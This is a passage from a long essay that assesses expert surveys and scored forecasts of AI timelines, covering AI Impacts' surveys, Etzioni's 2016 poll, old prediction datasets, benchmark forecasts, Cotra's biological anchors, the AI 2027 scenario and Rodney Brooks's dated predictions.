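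The questions that came before the FAOL question may explain part of the difference between the FAOL and HLMI answers. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too. They had therefore spent several minutes thinking about hard cases before they were asked about full automation. People answering the HLMI question had no such preparation and may have pictured an impressive machine without asking whether it could do every job.

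The sequence of dates does not make the later ones reliable. In the raw medians listed in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents expected the last occupations to be automatable in 100 years but all occupations in 90. Their median estimate of the chance of achieving high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years was 10%, but for full automation it was 0.01%.

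Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. They also mention that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues treat FAOL as later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the organisers told both groups to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment could explain the gap only if many respondents ignored that instruction.

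AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the HLMI and FAOL answers. It recommends much more confidently that reports show the range of individual responses. Quoting only the HLMI date makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than their answers as a whole imply, while quoting only the FAOL date makes them seem to expect it later.

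### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out what eminent researchers thought of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The field's main professional association, AAAI, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to AI. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies (41%):

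- in the next 10 years: 0%;
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%;
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%;
- never: 25%.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, and the headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he combined the last two groups and reported that about 92% of the fellows put superintelligence there. He also printed some of the fellows' comments, which are reproduced in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. One fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

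In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that the poll had not included a question about danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked about it, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered them gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. He and Dafoe added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Bostrom himself had written that the medians in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell also said that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should ignore climate change too.

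Their other main claim, that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's, was right about the dates. The highly cited researchers in the earlier poll gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050 and thought superintelligence might take decades more. Anyone with those views would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years", which in 2016 meant after 2041.

The two surveys agree less on "never", which a quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose. Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had said that the probability of human-level AI would never reach 50%. The figures are not directly comparable, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a harder target, and his respondents could not give a probability. But a quarter of a distinguished group ruling out superintelligence altogether is a sign of skepticism, and Dafoe and Russell passed over it quickly. They joked that the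 headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. That headline would also have overstated the result, since someone can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable.

In a rejoinder dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that people should avoid personal attacks, that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said his article had offered "unique data", acknowledged that they still differed on many details, and concluded that "time will tell". He did not answer the objection that his data on dates did not support a headline about danger. He was less dismissive elsewhere, telling Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent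 AI as something 50 or 100 years away, or more.

Etzioni's poll also cannot show that experts expected superintelligence to take centuries, because a fellow who expected it in 2045 would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2800. The only evidence that any fellows expected it to take centuries is in their comments, and Etzioni chose which comments to publish.

### Who answered, and how people asked

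Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply, and in principle they could have held very different views from those who did. This is a serious problem for Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which the AGI enthusiasts replied at more than six times the rate of the Greek researchers and supplied 42% of the answers. In their invitation, Müller and Bostrom asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", but they also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, which may have put those people off. The highly cited group is a better guide to mainstream opinion, though it has only 29 people.

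AI Impacts took more precautions. Its invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid people to respond, and in 2023 it looked up the backgrounds of many who had not responded. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They also expected HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate made the published date slightly too late. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. These findings don't suggest that a hidden majority of researchers thought AGI was centuries away, though they don't rule it out.

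*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 survey who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. The North American figure corresponds to 2090, close to the median of 2093 among the people Ford interviewed. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' dates. The best-known skeptics nearly all worked in North America, so their views were probably more typical of their colleagues there than of AI researchers worldwide.

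The choice of sample can matter even more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a 2025 forecasting survey whose respondents were mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, about twenty years earlier than the 2026 panel's median, although the two groups answered different questions.

The form of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked half its respondents when HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. In 2016 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the second gave it 30%. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. A larger sample would not fix this, because averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not a bias that everyone shares.

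Individual answers varied widely. According to Slate Star Codex, some respondents in 2016 were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The surveys therefore do not support claims that experts agreed on a date, early or late.

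The surveys also cannot show who was right. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the framing effects are a reason to doubt even the averages. Forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

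### Researchers' views on waiting

AI Impacts also asked about something close to the waiting premise. Its surveys summarised Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked how important this problem was and how valuable it was to work on now. In 2016, 70% of respondents called it at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. By 2023, a majority called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

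When asked about AI safety research in general, 49% of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give it more priority, and only 11% wanted it to have less. In 2023, 70% wanted it to have more. Thinking Russell's problem less valuable to work on was therefore not quite the same as thinking that safety research could wait. Many of those who held that view of Russell's problem evidently had some reason other than believing that HLMI was centuries away, since the typical respondent in 2016 gave it even odds of arriving within about 45 years.

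## Studies that scored past forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2200, so researchers have looked for patterns in old predictions of human-level AI and checked forecasts of smaller milestones whose dates have passed. AI usually did better on tests than forecasters predicted, especially in mathematics, but several famous predictions about AI in workplaces and on roads did not come true by their deadlines.

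### Old predictions of human-level AI

The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made the first large collection of AI predictions. To build it, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

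To compare the statements, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the speaker gave a 50% chance. If someone gave a date only for an achievement lesser or greater than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged. Some cases needed a judgement call, such as "within thirty years", which could be a range or a deadline. He included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, though he writes in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by it.

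The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. A common explanation is that predicting AI in twenty years makes a researcher's work sound relevant, but nobody will check the prediction during that researcher's career. They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

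Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated it, giving standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. But the finding came from a spreadsheet error, as Katja Grace explained in May 2016 in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The dataset had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" meant relying on an expert's unexplained judgement. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

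Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years. The corresponding shares were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey summaries from the data, which left 65 predictions. For predictions made since 2000, its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the six people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

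A person's occupation helps predict their timeline, but it doesn't show which occupation to believe. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives two possible reasons for the gaps. AGI researchers may know something that others don't, or people who already thought AGI was close may be more likely to work on it.

### Why the old record counts against distant dates too

The failed predictions of AI within twenty years do not support the conclusion that long timelines are safer, because distant predictions have not had time to fail. Suppose that in 1985 three people predicted human-level AI in 10, 25 and 100 years. By 2012 the first two predictions would have failed and the third would not, however poor the reasoning behind it. A list of failures would therefore include only the two shorter forecasts.

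Armstrong and Sotala made a related mistake. They found that 15 failed predictions had a similar distribution of waiting times to the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared the old ones' faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed predictions are bound to have disproportionately short waiting times, so if the two distributions match, recent predictions must differ from old ones. A direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 still found them similar, although the six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic.

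Collections of public statements also lean towards early dates. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later, which would make sense if people with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them. Judging the field by its embarrassing quotations therefore makes it look more optimistic than it was.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument is unaffected by the spreadsheet error. It draws on research showing that people do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as short-range forecasting, and badly at unique tasks without it. The argument applies at least as strongly to long timelines as to short ones, because someone who predicts human-level AI in 2200 will never get feedback, while someone who predicts it in 2030 eventually will.

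They also distinguished "grind", which is work of a known kind, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Their example was that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. If AGI needs new ideas, as Ng believed, nobody can predict when it will arrive either.

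The paper's advice was to increase the uncertainty in any AI timeline "dramatically". For someone with a distant median date, that means taking early arrival more seriously. Suppose a forecaster's median wait is 200 years, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

- if the forecaster is 80% sure that the wait is between 100 and 400 years, the chance of human-level AI within 30 years is about 0.02%;
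- if the 80% range is 20 to 2,000 years, the chance within 30 years is about 15%.

The median is the same in both cases, so a person can keep saying "probably centuries" while the chance of having to deal with the technology in their lifetime rises several hundredfold.

The 2014 paper includes one case in which a skeptic clearly did better than the experts. In 1955, four people with excellent credentials proposed the field's founding workshop, expecting significant progress in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, argued in 1965 that the optimism of the day would fade, and it did. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that by every reasonable measure people should have trusted the workshop's organisers more than Dreyfus. His success is a good reason to listen to outsiders, but he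 was right about the following decade or so, which is much easier to predict than the following two centuries.

Even agreeing on who was right can be difficult. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and called the results surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of futurists including Kurzweil in 2022 and found them generally wrong, as Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

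### Forecasts of milestones

Forecasts of specific achievements are easier to score. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would achieve many individual tasks, as well as HLMI. The median respondent expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was producing passable ones at the end of 2022, which made the forecast about four years too late. Respondents expected machines to translate as well as an amateur by 2024, which was roughly right. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker within about six years, but in 2022 none could.

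In August 2021, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group at Berkeley offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting AI performance on four benchmarks, or standard tests. Forecasters had to predict the best score in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos and whether they could classify images that someone had altered to fool them.

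*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that progress over the first year had been much faster than forecast on MATH and MMLU, somewhat faster on video, and somewhat slower on the altered images. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, but AI reached that level in 2022, on the day that year's question closed. If the result had come out a day later, the measured error would have been far smaller, but the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following months. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate opinion from a team of forecasters with a strong record, who considered a score of 50% fairly optimistic even for 2026.

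The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and encouraged them to try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
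|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 68% | About 11 points too low |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Gold-level score in July 2025 | Gave the outcome 1 chance in 43 |
| The same | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | The same | Gave the outcome 1 chance in 12 |
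| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | $3.00 too low |
| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | 32 times too high |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on that question and three language-model benchmarks, and AI experts had given 24.6%. The four questions are not independent tests, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models could explain all four misses. But the climate results show that these forecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. They expected far too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, and the climate experts were even more optimistic than the superforecasters.

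Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

Practice seems to have helped. Before the second year of his contest, Steinhardt published his own forecasts, with reasons. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the best MMLU score was only moderately above his median for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and then Hypermind, whose forecasters had again missed badly on MMLU. Corridor conversations had led him to think experts were worse than professional forecasters, but he found that they did better when they had to write down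 probabilities. Armstrong and Sotala's account of feedback would predict this, and it is a reason to discount offhand remarks like "hundreds of years" more heavily than considered estimates.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in 2026

Even after 2022, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, reviewed the previous year and a half of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

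He predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but his forecasts were still too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on a competitive programming benchmark by the same date, and the best score passed 50% a year before then. Forecasters also expected AI to need until the end of 2026 to succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

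The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, which would be about 28 years earlier. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel was closer in November 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

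Todd has an interest in the conclusion, since it makes his 2025 article look cautious, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But most of them had numbers and deadlines, and he reports his own misses in detail. He gives two reasons for them. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often split the difference between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. He also thought of scores as rising by a fixed number of points instead of multiplying, so after a rise from 2% to 4% he would expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, not 20%. This error grows over time. A score that doubles every six months goes from 5% to 80% in two years, but a forecaster who sees the first doubling and expects five more points every six months will predict 25%.

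He and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd found none.

### Biological anchors

People who worried about AI risk made the same kind of error. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when "transformative AI", with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, would become affordable to build. Her method had four steps:

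1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological reference points or "anchors". These ran from the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, to all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup>.
2. Reduce that requirement each year as researchers find more efficient algorithms.
3. Project the falling price of computation and the growing sums that companies would spend on it.
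4. Find the year in which the largest affordable training run meets the requirement.

She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and got a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

The second step turned out to be a weak point. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models the halving time was about eight months. Over five years, the first rate reduces the computation needed by a factor of about four, and the second by a factor of about 180. Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* is named after this kind of failure. One commenter there had long assumed that forecasters predicted earlier dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but had come to think that reports like Cotra's were biased towards later dates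 that sounded respectable. The commenter admitted that this theory is hard to test.

Transformative AI by Cotra's definition has not arrived, so her date could still prove right or even too early. The error so far is in the inputs to her forecast. Her report fits poorly with the view that people concerned about AI pick alarming dates. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2070, though he later became known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within three years.

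### Deadlines that AI missed

Optimists have missed many dates since 2015, most famously for self-driving cars. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in a small number of them in 2025, with safety monitors on board.

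In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed and hospitals still employ radiologists, so he was much too confident. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall, reports that in September 2026 Hinton admitted that his predictions about jobs had been wrong and that AI had made workers more productive without replacing them. In 2018 he had also forecast that a machine able to hold a long conversation like a person was 10 to 100 years away, which was, if anything, too cautious.

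AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses. Besides Hinton's, they were:

- Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025;
- one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

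The one correct forecast was of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Todd judged company leaders more kindly because he allowed for delay. He found that things they expected within six months usually happened in six to eighteen, up to a year late. Even with that allowance, Musk's prediction about general intelligence and his predictions about cars were wrong.

A longer list, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, has 44 missed predictions by 30 named people, including 21 made between 2016 and 2025. Since it contains only misses, it shows that overconfidence is common but cannot show how common. Nobody seems to have made an equally long list of failed predictions that AI would not do something by a given year. Such a list is harder to compile because skeptics in the 2010s rarely attached years to their claims.

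The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. They presented it as a plausible course of events, and their own median dates were somewhat later. In November 2025, as progress lagged behind the scenario, Kokotajlo said his timeline had lengthened to around 2030.

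Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. At the time of the review, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

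Some short timelines lengthened in late 2025, with good reason, but the size of the change matters when it is cited in support of long timelines. The forecasters calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

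### Test scores and general intelligence

Underestimating benchmark scores does not prove that someone's AGI date was too late. A benchmark has fixed questions with checkable answers, and AI developers can train for exactly that kind of work, but AGI has to handle every other kind as well. Chess had already turned out to measure less than researchers believed. If the same is true of MATH, a forecaster could have underestimated scores on it by 38 points and still be right that general intelligence is far away.

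Another reason for caution is that tournament participants who did well on the questions with known answers did not hold consistently different views about long-term risks, from AI or anything else. All the correlations were close to zero. Skill at forecasting dates might carry over better than skill at forecasting risks, but no study has yet shown that it does. Two of the tournament's questions may provide more evidence in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

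How much the errors count against a skeptic depends on the skeptic's reasons. Someone who thought AGI was centuries away because machines could not do original mathematics has lost the main support for that date. The errors do much less to weaken the case of a skeptic who argued that robots cannot handle ordinary objects, because the optimistic forecast about folding laundry was wrong.

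## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and public wagers

Rodney Brooks is the skeptic whose forecasts are easiest to check, because he published a long list of dated predictions and has publicly reviewed it ever since. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which has put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes. The list doesn't include AGI, but it covers many smaller milestones that bear on his reasons for expecting a long wait. He separately gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2200.

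Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, published the list on 1 January 2018, with one table each for self-driving cars, for robotics and AI, and for space travel. He used three labels:

- "no earlier than" a year means that the event will not happen before that year;
- "by" a year means that it will have happened by then;
- "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

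Some of Brooks's predictions have both an earliest and a latest date. He promised to review the list every January until 2050. In the same post, he wrote that people were "less than 1% of the way there" on human-level intelligence, then admitted that he had made up the percentage.

In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), Brooks introduced a colour code for his forecasts: green for accurate, red for too pessimistic (he had predicted a technology would arrive later than it did) and blue for too optimistic. He counted 14 greens, one red and one blue in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he judged that the list had "held up pretty well", though he had been slightly too optimistic overall. He retired the tables in July 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he settled seven more entries early, some of them dated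 2028, which left 19 open.

### The AI and robotics entries

| Entry | Forecast in 2018 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Already happening when he wrote it |
| Technical press reports those limits | By 2018 | He counts it as met |
| Popular press says the deep-learning era is over | By 2020 | He counts it as met; doubtful |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Too pessimistic, by his own account |
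| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | He counts it as met; doubtful |
| Press and researchers move past the Turing test and Asimov's laws | No earlier than 2022 | He counts it as met |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, products no earlier than 2030 and 2035 | First date held; others open |
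| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | He settled it early, as correct |
| Robot that carries a parcel from vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | First date held; he settled the second early |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic, by his own account |
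| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | Open |

Brooks's best predictions were about robots that have to work in ordinary homes. In January 2026 he knew of no home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step, excluding small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children. For elderly care he knew of a few laboratory demonstrations of single tasks, such as helping someone out of bed, but by July he said none worked "again and again". The two dates in 2028 are still more than a year away, so his verdicts on them are also forecasts, though fairly safe ones.

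Scoring Brooks's delivery prediction depends a little on what counts as a demonstration. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company released a film of a humanoid robot stepping out of a van and carrying a parcel to a doorstep. Brooks calls the film theatre. The wording of his prediction supports him, because it required the robot to put the parcel inside the door.

His forecasts about deep learning are more doubtful. When a commenter objected in 2018 that the technique was not going away, he replied that he meant only that the "hype bubble" around it would burst. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, counted the popular-press forecast as met, citing an *Economist* article that said people were starting to understand AI's limitations. That is weaker evidence than an article announcing the end of an era, and he conceded in the same entry that hype was still the main theme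 of press coverage. He also endorsed a comparison of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a ouija board, less than two years before ChatGPT came out. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", but in January 2026 he described "peak popular hype" and massive investment instead.

Brooks's forecast of the "next big thing" is the clearest case of a generous grade. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) said that all the candidates so far seemed to be derivatives of deep learning, and that if he got nothing else he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". One candidate he named was the transformer, the network design behind large language models (LLMs). A year later, just after ChatGPT's release, he thought the winner might be "neuro-symbolic" AI,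 which combines neural networks with older methods based on symbols. In 2024 he decided that the next big thing was LLMs and marked the forecast correct. But LLMs are deep neural networks, as he explains in his January 2026 scorecard, so by his 2022 standard he should have marked himself down. He was right that something new would capture the field's attention, which happened in 2023, and that researchers had already published its key idea, which they did in 2017.

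Brooks was stricter about conversational agents. In January 2024 he gave ChatGPT credit for half the entry because it could speak and did not fall into obvious patterns, but said it lacked long-term memory. Two years later he still thought it needed something like a memory of past episodes. A more lenient judge might say the forecast was met, because in 2024 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT remember details from earlier conversations. Brooks has little to lose by being strict here, since judging his own forecast too optimistic supports his general view that technology takes longer than people expect.

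The hardest entries to score are the ones closest to general intelligence. Brooks gave no test for whether a robot has "any real idea about its own existence", and he said the mouse entry would need a separate blog post to explain. One commenter pointed out that a robot only has to *seem* as faithful as a dog, which developers could achieve with shortcuts, and expected robots to offer something like the company of a pet within five years. Brooks's newer forecasts, for the decade to 2036, are similarly hard to score. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", but gives no threshold for "pathetic".

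In January 2026, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes", because he had expected something big but had "no idea it would be LLMs". A year earlier, Brooks (2025) had called it a surprise that they worked so well. He says the other development he missed was the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later.

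### "Hemming and hawing"

In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have arrived much earlier than he forecast, but in a different form from the one people had promised. His main example is Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2018 he had written that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in any major US city before 2032. Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he did not count it as such a service because people help the cars.

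Waymo's cars do get human help. Remote staff can tell a car to go around a stopped lorry or to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes requested confirmation from staff. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up.

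A category like this is fair if the forecaster defined it in advance and it matters to what was forecast. Brooks has a reasonable case on both counts. In January 2019, long before Waymo's San Francisco service, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". He had also said in 2018 that he was forecasting viable businesses, and remote staff add to a taxi company's costs. The same reasoning clearly excludes Tesla's taxis that carry a safety monitor, since each still needs an employee on board.

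But the category also keeps his prediction from being counted as a miss. Brooks did not mention remote help in the 2018 entry, and he accepts that Waymo's staff advise the cars but do not steer or brake, which is hard to describe as operating a car remotely. If any human help disqualifies a service, even closing a door, almost no taxi company could prove him wrong.

He has also applied the standard inconsistently. In another entry, he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 he relaxed that test to count services like Waymo's, even with their remote staff. The forecast was safe either way, because Waymo had served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have had to expand fivefold in 2027. But if Waymo's service counts as driverless for the 50-city forecast, it should also count for the one-city forecast,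 which would make his 2032 date about eight years too late. The fairest assessment is that taxis with no driver on board came much sooner than he forecast, but they still need some human help.

### How much his record is worth

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it is easy to satisfy for a long time, as is a forecast that AGI is distant. Brooks sometimes treats his dates as more than lower limits. In July 2026 he said his 2030 and 2035 dates for home-robot products were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated the technology, although both forecasts would be correct if the products arrived late.

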